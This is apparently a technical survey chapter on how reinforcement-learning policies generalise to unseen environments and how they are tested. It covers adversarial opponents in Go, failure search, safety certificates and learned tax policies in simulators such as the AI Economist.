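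Choosing levels that maximise regret can misdirect training even when regret is calculated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The correct choice gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, so the agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. The remaining levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, where regret can't exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret will therefore keep producing the two T-mazes, from which the agent can learn nothing more, and stop producing the mazes it could still learn to solve. The paper proposes fixing the agent's behaviour in the highest-regret levels and then minimising regret over the rest.

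Learnability does not fully solve this problem. An agent that guesses at random solves each T-maze half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability score. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that learnability equals the variance of the return when the only outcomes are success and failure, and variance can come from luck as well as from incomplete learning.

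### Ordinary algorithms compared with specialised ones

Good theoretical arguments support these methods, but an early comparison found that ordinary training often did better. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) used six control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. Each task had three versions. One kept quantities such as mass and force at their default values, one drew them from a range around the defaults, and one drew them from more extreme values on either side of that range.

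The study tested two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, each alone, with EPOpt, and with RL², a method for training policies that adapt. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks. "Different" combines three tests whose contexts came from a wider or more extreme range than the training contexts.

| Algorithm | Default settings | Varied settings | Different |
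|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| A2C with RL² | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| PPO with RL² | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms generalise better overall than specialised ones. Training in varied contexts was enough for fairly good results in similar contexts. EPOpt improved PPO in three of the six tasks and made it worse in the other three. On the hopping robot, it nearly doubled PPO's success with varied settings. The three tasks where it helped all have continuous actions, such as how hard to push.

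The study shows that a better objective doesn't help if the algorithm can no longer learn the task, but it doesn't show that the specialised methods' objectives are wrong. A2C with EPOpt mostly failed to learn even the default tasks. This may be because EPOpt collected 100 complete episodes before each update, which left room for only 150 updates. RL² needs a network with memory, and PPO with such a network did badly even without RL². The "different" column is also hard to interpret, because two of its three tests used policies trained only on the default settings.

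### Racing drones on unseen tracks

The strongest recent result comes from drone racing and uses an ordinary objective, the average return over many tracks. Green, Xing and colleagues trained one policy on 96 simulated tracks at a time (*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, June 2026). When the return on a track stopped changing, the system became likely to replace that track with a new one. The track generator placed gates along a smooth closed curve drawn through random points, so every track had at least one smooth route.

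In simulation, the policy completed at least one lap without crashing in 69.8% of trials on 40 unseen tracks. An earlier method for generalising across tracks succeeded in 2.4% of trials, and policies trained on a single track succeeded in 0%. A version that steered using camera images and a few measurements of its own motion succeeded in 60.8%.

Green and colleagues then flew a real drone on four tracks designed by people, and it completed all four. The table gives lap times in seconds, with a separate specialist policy for each track.

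| Track | Specialist, simulated | General policy, simulated | General policy, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 3.27 |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 3.51 |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 5.28 |

Real laps took 6.6% longer than simulated ones on average. The general policy was slower than the specialists on every track, taking about 18% longer on average and 37% longer on Kidney. Green and colleagues report a difference of 14.5% because they divide by the general policy's times instead of the specialists'.

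The specialists had memorised their routes. One crashed after passing through a gate that the researchers had added directly on the path it already flew. Another turned the wrong way on a new track, apparently because its training track began with a turn in that direction.

When the generator placed gates on the training tracks at random instead of along a curve, the main score, which combines success and speed, fell by half. Replacing the tracks once learning had levelled off raised the score by about 10% compared with never replacing them, while replacing them at random times lowered it by 3%.

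The hardware result is impressive but narrow. A drone with a 70% chance of completing each new track would still complete four out of four about a quarter of the time. External cameras also measured the drone's position, so the flights did not test whether it could navigate by sight. Of the 40 simulated test tracks, 31 came from the same generator as the training tracks. Green and colleagues have not tested other families of tracks, moving gates or new obstacles. The 30% failure rate also matters because one crash often destroys a racing drone.

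### Policies that infer their context

RL² trains an adaptive policy by giving its network a memory of past observations, actions and rewards. It keeps the same context for several episodes in a row, so the network can use what happened in one episode to do better in the next.

Other methods describe the context explicitly. Robust Successor Features, which Nikulski and colleagues published in September 2026, represents an environment by two lists of numbers, w for its rewards and p for its dynamics. A network learns a table of predictions τ for each state and action, and the estimated return is the product pᵀτw. When the environment changes, the policy can be adapted with new values of p and w, without retraining the network. The method assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, which Nikulski and colleagues note may not hold in complex tasks such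 as robot control.

They tested the method on a three-by-four grid, where the agent sometimes slips sideways and receives a small penalty for each step. They trained it on four combinations of slip probability and step penalty and tested it on 620. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method that represents only the rewards. Almost all the test combinations were within the range of the four training ones. They also gave the agent the true values of p and w, so the test did not measure whether it could work them out.

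In a further experiment, the agent had to estimate both lists from its first interactions. Judged by return over the first 50 steps, it adapted quickly in all the unseen environments, while the alternatives adapted in only some. However, a few wasted steps do little harm in a grid.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also adapted a policy to a new context by using data from it to update the distribution of simulated contexts. They placed the hopping robot in a setting that was very unlikely under the original distribution. After five episodes there, retraining in the updated simulator produced a policy that could hop without falling, and after 11 episodes it produced a good one. Ordinary training from scratch needed more than 20,000 episodes to match it. However, the method relied on restarting the robot after it fell, which has no equivalent in an epidemic because a country cannot repeat the first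 month.

An adaptive policy needs early observations that distinguish the possible contexts. In the epidemic simulator, a week of reliable counts is enough to tell an infection rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4, but those counts don't show how much a school closure would reduce contacts. The policy can learn that only after schools close and the effect has had time to appear. Until then, it has to act on its initial assumptions, which must be safe enough that an early mistake does no lasting damage.

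Memory is also unnecessary when the current observation contains the information the policy needs. In the drone study, the policy received the positions of the next two gates, and adding memory lowered the score by 13%.

### Changes that training left out

Each of these methods trains a policy for a limited set of contexts. The developer sets the distribution for domain randomisation and EPOpt, the possible dynamics in a robust Markov decision process, and the forces available to an adversary. PAIRED generates its own mazes, but only those its generator can build. The theoretical guarantees apply only within these sets.

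Varying some physical properties during training can also protect a policy against changes in others. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopping robot with a fixed torso mass while varying friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy coped with a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass had also varied in training. This is plausible because torso mass and friction both affect how the robot responds to its own movements, so practice with changes in one helps with changes in the other.

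An omitted change may also be unlike anything in training. For example, if public compliance varies between training episodes but stays constant within each one, an epidemic policy never trains on compliance that declines during an epidemic. Adding more compliance levels or using a worst-case objective over them would not help, because developers first have to add declining compliance to the simulator.

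Developers have to judge which changes are plausible enough to include. With a wider set, a worst-case policy becomes more cautious, and more of an average-case policy's training goes to contexts that may never occur.

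## Testing a trained policy on unseen environments

Developers need to test a policy in contexts not used in training, whichever method produced it. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, from measuring average return in new contexts to proving that a specific failure cannot happen.

### Choosing held-out contexts

A held-out context is one that the developers set aside before training. Setting it aside early matters because developers, like policies, can overfit. If a team tests a policy, adjusts the reward and tests again in the same contexts, it will tend to keep adjustments that happen to suit those contexts, and the final score will be too high. To avoid this, the team can set aside two groups of contexts, one to use as often as it likes while making adjustments and another to use only once, at the end.

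Suppose an epidemic simulator has two settings, the infection rate β and the share of people who follow restrictions. The final test might use these groups:

| Contexts | β per day | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.20 to 0.40 | 60% to 90%, but at least 70% when β is above 0.35 |
| Inside the range | new values from the training region | new values from the training region |
| New combination | 0.35 to 0.40 | 60% to 70% |
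| Faster virus | 0.50 to 0.60 | 60% to 90% |
| Lower compliance | 0.20 to 0.40 | 40% to 50% |

Each group needs its own result. The invented policy in the first section returned −14.5 on average inside the training range and −55 outside it. If nine in ten test contexts were inside, the overall average would be about −19, which looks close to the training average of −14. (A later section describes a pandemic study that varied such assumptions over a whole grid.)

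Testers should also compare the policy's results with those of the best available alternative, such as current practice or a simple threshold rule, run in the same contexts and with the same random events. A return of −55 is poor, but it is still better than the −80 of a permanent lockdown.

Testing a policy in contexts progressively further from its training range gives more information than testing it on a single group outside that range, because it shows how far the policy gets before it fails. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses numbered series of tasks. In one series, a car's starting point moves one unit further left with each task. Agents train on the first five tasks and are tested on the next 15.

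The number of contexts usually affects the precision of the average return more than the number of episodes in each. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 between contexts and another 10 between episodes in the same context. With 50 episodes in each of 20 contexts, the average return has a standard error of 2.3. A tester who treated the 1,000 episodes as independent would report 0.45, about a fifth of the true figure.

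Held-out contexts from the training simulator share its errors and its misleading cues, such as the fixed position of the coin in CoinRun. A second, independently built simulator is a better test. Singh's walking policies, for example, fell over in his hand-built physics simulator. If testers have only records of past decisions, they can't run the policy in a new context and have to estimate its return indirectly, which a later section covers.

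### Repeating the training

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce a good policy and a bad one. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much this variation affects published comparisons. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate typical papers, most of which had used three to five runs.

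The median score over the games, the usual summary, took 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. Even with 100 runs, two evaluations of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. On Procgen, one method had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating an earlier method on a randomly chosen game, although its developers had claimed an improvement.

Some papers also reported the highest score from several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm this more generous way, it far outperformed a newer one that had seemed better.

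Since few teams can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, works as follows:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the overall score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

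The intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This works well for comparing algorithms, because a few extreme runs can't decide the result, but it is a bad way to check safety. Suppose eight training runs give returns of −12, −12, −13, −13, −14, −14, −15 and −90. The interquartile mean is −13.5, and the −90 run has no effect on it. The ordinary mean is −22.9. A performance profile, which they also recommend, plots the share of runs above each possible score and would show the bad run.

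A few good runs are weak evidence that bad runs are rare. If ten runs all give acceptable policies, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If only five runs were done and all were acceptable, it could be as high as 45%.

These figures describe the training procedure, so they matter most when a policy will be retrained regularly, as Iannucci and colleagues' epidemic controller is every ten days. If a hospital or ministry will use one policy with fixed weights, that policy needs its own tests, however reliable the training procedure is.

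### Bad episodes of a good policy

A fixed policy also gets different returns in different episodes, because starting states and chance events vary. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, give the example of a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the other 15%. Another robot makes a slightly less good breakfast every day. The two robots can have the same average return, but most people would prefer the second.

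To take account of this, Flageat and colleagues score a policy by

mean return − α · spread,

where the user chooses α. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their own median. They tested the score on two simulated robots, with 256 episodes per policy and ten training runs per algorithm. On a four-legged robot with random starting positions, the algorithm SAC had an average return of 7,269, and a method called evolution strategies had 5,306. With α = 2,000 the scores were 3,646 and 4,627, so the ranking was reversed.

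However, the median deviations behind this reversal were only 1.70 and 0.31, a tiny fraction of the returns, and the ranking changes only when α exceeds roughly 1,400. The measure can also miss the problem it is meant to reveal. Suppose a superb breakfast scores 10, a burnt one scores 0, and the second robot always scores 8.5. Most of the first robot's returns equal its median of 10, so its median absolute deviation is zero, the same as the second robot's. Both robots then score 8.5 for any α. Flageat and colleagues chose the measure because outliers barely affect it, but outliers often matter most in safety testing.

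A low percentile, the average of the worst 5% of episodes and a count of catastrophes would all distinguish the two robots, but these measures need many episodes. In a test of 256 episodes, the worst 5% is only 13 episodes, and an event that happens once in 1,000 episodes will usually not appear.

### How many trials without a failure

If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

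p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

If a policy completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A policy that failed 1% of the time or more would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and every failure raises the number needed.

| Failures observed | Trials needed for a rate below 1% | Trials needed for a rate below 0.1% |
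|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Very rare disasters take an impractical amount of random testing to find. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a self-driving car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test the car for at least that many miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. In one of their experiments, a simulated humanoid robot learned to stand in fewer than 300,000 training episodes and then fell in about one episode in 110,000. If it were tested for another 300,000 random episodes, there would still be a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

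The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that nobody changes the policy partway through, and that the testers fix the number of trials in advance. Three hundred episodes in ten simulated countries are not 300 independent trials if the countries differ a lot. Testers who keep going until the result looks good can pass a policy that should fail. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for a card game and fixes the number of games beforehand for this reason. At 1,000 games, its measured win rate was uncertain by three percentage points either way, and reducing that to one point would take about 9,600 games.

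Choosing among several policies also weakens the result. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without failing. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. The team should therefore run new trials on the policy it picks.

Even a perfect result holds only for the distribution the trials came from. Three thousand runs without a failure at β between 0.2 and 0.4 do not bound the failure rate at β = 0.6. If 5% of real epidemics are of a kind the simulator never produces, and the policy fails in all of them, its real failure rate is at least 5%, no matter how many simulated runs it passes.

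### Searching for failures

In random testing, most episodes cover situations that the policy handles easily, whereas a directed search looks for difficult ones. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes where agents with human-level average performance would fail. They found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents also failed in these mazes, including some with very different networks, so the cause is probably a weakness in how such agents train rather than a quirk of one network.

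When failures are very rare, a search has little to go on, because almost every attempt ends in success. Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from the agent's own past. Earlier in training it failed much more often, and they assume that it failed in similar situations. Their method has four steps:

1. During training, record each starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
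2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many random starting conditions and run the finished agent only in the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat with new conditions until the agent fails.

They tried this on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on the humanoid. The first row of the table gives the median of five agents. The second row gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

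| | Car, random | Car, directed | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The random search took 77 hours to find a fall, while the directed search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reruns the starting conditions of past failures, usually beat random search. However, it found no failures for one of the humanoids, because that agent had learned to handle every condition in which it had once fallen.

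A search that deliberately picks hard cases finds failures more often than they would occur in use, so estimating the real failure rate requires a correction called importance sampling. Suppose that 1% of starting positions are hard, and that the agent fails in 1 of every 100 attempts from those and never from the rest. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them from hard positions, and sees five failures. Hard positions are 50 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure, and the estimated rate is (5 × 1/50) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

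The estimate can be too low if the predictor misses a type of failure. Suppose the agent fails once in 5,000 attempts from the supposedly safe positions. The true failure rate is then three times the estimate, but the 500 episodes from those positions have a 90% chance of showing no failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest running random tests in parallel, though they point out that random tests alone are unlikely to find any failures. When they tested 50 versions of the humanoid at random, 36 never fell, so the results could not be used to choose among those 36. The directed method picked a version more than three times as reliable.

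A failure may also need several things to go wrong in sequence. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, trains a second agent to choose a disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. This agent gets a reward when the system fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to find the most likely path to a failure. For example, a failure caused by two disturbances with a probability of 1 in 100 each earns more than one caused by five with a probability of 1 in 10 each, because the two together are ten times as likely. For an epidemic policy, the disturbances might be late hospital reports or a holiday that increases contacts. The result depends on the probabilities the tester assigns to the disturbances.

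Some search methods look for many different failures instead of the worst one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which collects varied game situations in which a policy does badly. MADRID needs no training and works with any kind of policy.

### Tests that developers can reuse

A search can also find situations that no policy could survive, and failing in those isn't evidence of a flaw. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) exclude such situations by running every candidate test with a group of strong policies and keeping a test only if at least one policy passes it. They prefer tests that most of the other policies fail. To keep the collection varied, they group the tests by how differently the policies behave in them and how confident the policies are, and keep only the hardest test in each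 group.

The researchers trained more than 100 policies in each of four small Atari-style games. Each test started from a chosen position, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. They used an existing search method to find tests that a single policy failed, then used the group of 15 strong policies to check whether those tests were solvable. They could confirm this for 89% of the tests in Seaquest, but only 38% in Space Invaders. The rest may have been impossible to pass.

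Tests that made one policy fail did not always make others fail. In Space Invaders, about 88% of other strong policies failed the same tests, but in Breakout only about a quarter did. Using 15 policies instead of one to choose the tests raised the failure rate among 20 other policies by 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game and search method. Sorting tests by type helped most in Space Invaders. Without it, the 2,500 hardest tests were nearly all alike and led to about two distinct observations per test, compared with about 31 when Betten and colleagues kept one test of each type.

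Such a collection could save a lot of work, since each additional policy can be run on the finished tests without a new search. But all the policies in this study came from the same training algorithm, so the tests may miss weaknesses that other algorithms produce. A public collection can also lose its value if developers train on it.

Finding a failure doesn't explain it. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) treat explaining failures as a separate problem that researchers have hardly begun to study. They published 63,000 recorded runs in which some actions did not work as intended, so that others can test methods for identifying the cause.

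### False readings and moved objects

A more demanding test lets an adversary control part of the environment and try to make the policy fail. In the most common version, the adversary can change each reading the policy observes, but only slightly, for example by at most 1%.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that such tests easily overstate robustness. The adversaries are themselves trained networks, and their strength depends on their training settings. Settings that produced the strongest adversary against one policy often produced a weak one against another, so a policy can look robust just because the testers tuned their adversaries badly. Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 adversaries for each policy, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

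They also propose a method for training more robust policies. The method calculates how far a small change in the observations could shift the policy's actions, then reweights episodes from ordinary training to estimate the return if every observation were wrong in the most harmful way. In simulated robot-control tasks, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with earlier methods, even against the larger set of adversaries.

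Outsiders can move objects near a robot, though they can seldom edit its sensor readings. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested the effect of such changes in a cooking game where agents make and serve onion soup. They changed the kitchen only in ways that could happen in normal play, such as leaving a dish on an empty counter. Well-chosen changes sharply reduced the rewards of widely used agents.

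Retraining with reinforcement learning alone may not work in the altered kitchens, because an agent that can no longer make soup earns no reward to learn from. Wang and Liu first taught the agents to act in the altered kitchens much as they had in the normal one, then continued with reinforcement learning. This made the agents much more robust.

### Opponents that learn

If a policy shares its environment with other agents, testers can train an opponent specifically to beat it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots. The robots had learned games such as a penalty shootout by playing against earlier versions of one another for at least 680 million steps. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, reports that the new opponents trained for less than 3% as long and still beat most of the robots reliably. In two of the games,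 they won without standing up or touching the other robot.

The new opponents won because of what the robots saw. When the researchers replaced a robot's view of its opponent with a fixed image of a normal starting position, it did worse against ordinary opponents but much better against the new ones. Retraining the robots against a new opponent protected them from that opponent, but another opponent trained from scratch then beat them, this time by tripping them up.

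The same thing happens to much stronger programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Amateurs can easily beat this opponent, but it leads KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned to use its strategy without a computer's help, and the strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

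*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added the losing positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues also put a version of the program through nine rounds in which an opponent looked for weaknesses and the program learned to resist it, and built another program with a different type of network. None of the three defences withstood newly trained opponents. The table gives results for the first two, with the computation used for the opponent as a share of that used for the defence or the defended program.

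| Defence | New opponent | Games won by the opponent | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions | Variant of the known attack | 92% | 8% |
| Example positions | New type of attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds | Opponent from the last round | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Opponent trained separately | 81% | under 5% |

The defences helped against known opponents. The program with example positions never lost to the original opponent, and the program trained for nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to opponents it had trained against. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy. Longer search also helped, and the 90% in the table fell to 42% when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. But another new opponent still won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at that setting. Go should be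 a favourable case for a defence, because the rules are exact and practice games are easy to generate. Nine rounds were not enough there, so a few rounds of fixing failures in an epidemic simulator are unlikely to remove them all.

More recent results come from simpler games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports that two card-playing programs were almost equal against each other but 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each program had only one such test. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary that removes some of a player's actions. Targeted removal had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a poker game with 50 states and 4.8 times the effect in a related game with 5,531. Further training did not restore the players' performance. An epidemic policy could also lose an action, for example if a court forbids school closures,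 so testers should remove its most important actions as well as random ones.

An adversary also needs a realistic objective. In a game that requires cooperation, a partner trained only to lower the score can do so by not helping, and every policy then fails. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense for a partner with some goal of its own. In the cooking game, this revealed a policy that relied on others always passing it clockwise, so two cooks could block each other indefinitely. A similar restriction would suit tests of tax rules or lockdowns, because people look for loopholes but rarely set out to ruin the outcome.

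Gleave recommends testing safety-critical policies with trained adversaries, because each successful attack shows that the policy can fail at least that badly. An unsuccessful attack doesn't establish the worst case, since a better adversary may succeed.

### Proofs and certificates

A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once. The usual method is to find a certificate, a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

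- B is zero or more in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or more now, it will be zero or more after the policy's next action.

The system then starts at zero or above and can never fall below it, so it never enters an unsafe state.

For example, suppose a region has 100 intensive-care beds and a policy that imposes restrictions whenever more than 60 are occupied. In the simulator, occupancy grows by at most 30% a week without restrictions and falls by at least 10% a week with them. Suppose also that at most 80 beds are occupied at the start. If 60 or fewer patients are in intensive care one week, there will be at most 78 the next. If there are 61 to 80, restrictions apply and there will be at most 72 the next week. Occupancy therefore never exceeds 80, so B = 80 − occupancy never becomes negative.

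The proof is complete only for this simulator. If a new variant increases occupancy by 80% in a week, 60 patients become 108 and the beds run out. Neither the proof nor any test inside the simulator would have shown this.

When the policy is a neural network, the third condition is harder to check, because it requires finding every action the network could choose within a range of observations. Standard methods, which Andam and colleagues use in their training procedure, compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's outputs. The simplest method passes a range of inputs through the network one unit at a time, but its limits can be much too wide. Suppose an input lies between 4 and 6, two units each pass it on unchanged, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but because the method treats the units separately, it only establishes that the output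 is between −2 and 2. If an output above 1 would trigger a lockdown, the method cannot rule out a lockdown. The limits tend to get looser with each layer, and tighter methods take more computation, so large networks are hard to verify.

These limits also apply only to a single decision, so proving that a small measurement error can't change today's action doesn't prove that a year of actions will be safe.

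Subramanian and colleagues extend certificates from a single task to a numbered series of tasks, like those of the car whose starting point keeps moving. A planning program first produces demonstrations, which are routes that reach the goal and others that hit the obstacle. A neural network then learns to give every state in every task a value C, such that:

1. C is zero or more at every safe state along the demonstrations.
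2. C falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the car reaches the goal.
3. C is lower in each task than in the one before.
4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

They prove that if a function meets all four conditions for a set of routes, each of those routes reaches its goal safely. Suppose C starts at 9 and must fall by at least 0.5 per step without going below zero. The car must then reach the goal within 18 steps, and it can't hit the obstacle because C would be negative there.

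The theorem covers only the demonstrations, and anyone can see whether those reach the goal. For a trained policy on unseen tasks, Subramanian and colleagues instead count how often its route breaks one of the conditions. If C goes from 3 to 2.5 and then up to 2.7, the rise to 2.7 is a violation. They compared standard algorithms with ones designed to generalise, using simulated cars and robot arms, and found that algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Most of the algorithms did badly when there was an obstacle, and in some runs more than 90% of the states were violations.

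Part of this agreement is built into the method, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. A car that crashes halfway through its run has a violation rate of around 50% even if it drove perfectly until then. Counting violations also requires running the policy on the unseen tasks, where the tester can see directly whether it succeeds. Violations are still useful because they show where a route first goes wrong, which a count of successes does not.

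The simulators in these experiments had no randomness and between two and eight state variables. An epidemic simulator with five groups of people has about as few, but one that tracks every individual has far more. Certificates also exist for systems with randomness, though Subramanian and colleagues note that earlier methods each certify one policy on one task. A low violation rate on the first 15 unseen tasks is therefore useful evidence about the policy, but it does not guarantee the result on the sixteenth.

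The table lists what each kind of test can establish.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out contexts inside the training range | Average return in new contexts of a familiar kind | Reliance on cues that hold in every context; rare failures |
| Held-out contexts outside the range | How quickly the return falls as a chosen setting changes | The effect of changes that nobody included |
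| Several training runs | Whether the training procedure usually gives good policies | Whether the policy in use is safe |
| Low percentiles and worst-case averages | How bad the worst few percent of episodes are | Events too rare to appear in the sample |
| N independent trials without a failure | A failure rate below about 3/N, with 95% confidence | The failure rate under any other distribution |
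| Directed search | Particular failures, often at low cost | That no failures exist, if it finds none |
| Reusable test collection | Weaknesses that many policies share | Weaknesses peculiar to a new policy |
| Trained adversaries | A lower limit on how badly the policy can fail | Safety against the next adversary |
| Violations of a learned certificate | Where behaviour departs from the demonstrated pattern | A guarantee for unseen tasks |
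| Formal proof | That a specified failure cannot occur in the simulator, from any state the proof covers | That the simulator matches reality |

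## Economic, epidemic and climate policies learned in simulation

A government cannot rehearse a tax reform on its own population, whereas a robot can try its policy on real ground and a Go program can play real opponents. People, firms and other governments may also change their behaviour once they know what the government will do. Researchers have therefore built simulators in which the people or governments that respond are learning agents too.

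### A planner and its taxpayers

In the AI Economist, a simulated government sets income taxes while simulated workers learn how to respond to them. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) introduced the system at the software company Salesforce in *The AI Economist*. Their 2021 paper, which has the same main title, tested it in more economies.

The main simulator is a small grid world with four or ten workers. They collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins, and the more skilled workers earn more per house. An episode lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year a planner, which is also a trained policy, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Each worker tries to maximise

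u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is its coins after tax, L is its total labour, and η determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. In many of the experiments the planner's aim is to maximise equality times productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. Multiplying the two is a value judgement, since a schedule that halves income and doubles equality gets the same score as before.

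Training both levels at once is unstable. Every new tax schedule changes the workers' rewards, and the planner then judges the schedule by workers who have not yet adapted to it. Zheng and colleagues stagger the learning:

1. Workers start with low labour costs and no taxes, so early mistakes don't discourage them from working. The costs then rise gradually.
2. Taxes come in, but the planner's choices are almost random. The workers meet many different schedules and learn to respond to each.
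3. The planner starts to learn which rates raise welfare, while the workers keep adapting.

They first checked the method in a one-step economy of 100 workers, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived the best tax schedule in 2001. The planner found nearly the same schedule. In the grid world, where no exact solution is known, it beat Saez's formula on equality times productivity by over 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. (The 2020 paper had reported 16% with four.) On a welfare measure that gives more weight to low earners, the gains were 8% and 2%.

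The formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes react to tax rates. Zheng and colleagues used the value that worked best, about 3, whereas a standard estimate from the simulated incomes would have been 0.87. They attribute much of the difference to trade. When the most skilled builder faces a higher tax, it buys less wood and stone, so the other workers earn less too, and the formula leaves out this effect.

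The workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays only 60. High earners in the simulation learned to alternate between high and low incomes like this, but the planner's schedule still outperformed the alternatives.

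The best tax schedule depended on the map. In one set of worlds, the planner taxed high incomes more or less than low ones depending on whether the two most skilled workers started in the half with more resources. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the method adapts well. This dependence also makes a schedule learned in one economy poor evidence about what would work in another. Rawat calls the tax result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the welfare measure and on the assumption that workers can respond only in the ways the simulator includes.

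Larger simulators don't necessarily produce more believable results. Rawat describes a 2025 study that simulated 1,000 households in an economy calibrated to US data. The learned taxes raised output per head to four times the level under Saez's formula, and improved on the 2022 US federal schedule nineteen-fold. No tax reform could plausibly do that in a real economy, so the figures probably reflect errors in the simulator that the planner learned to exploit.

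### Tests with human participants

Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people, who played the game for money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four played five-minute episodes under four systems in random order: no taxes, a version of the US federal schedule, Saez's formula and the learned schedule. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on the coins they earned and the labour they spent.

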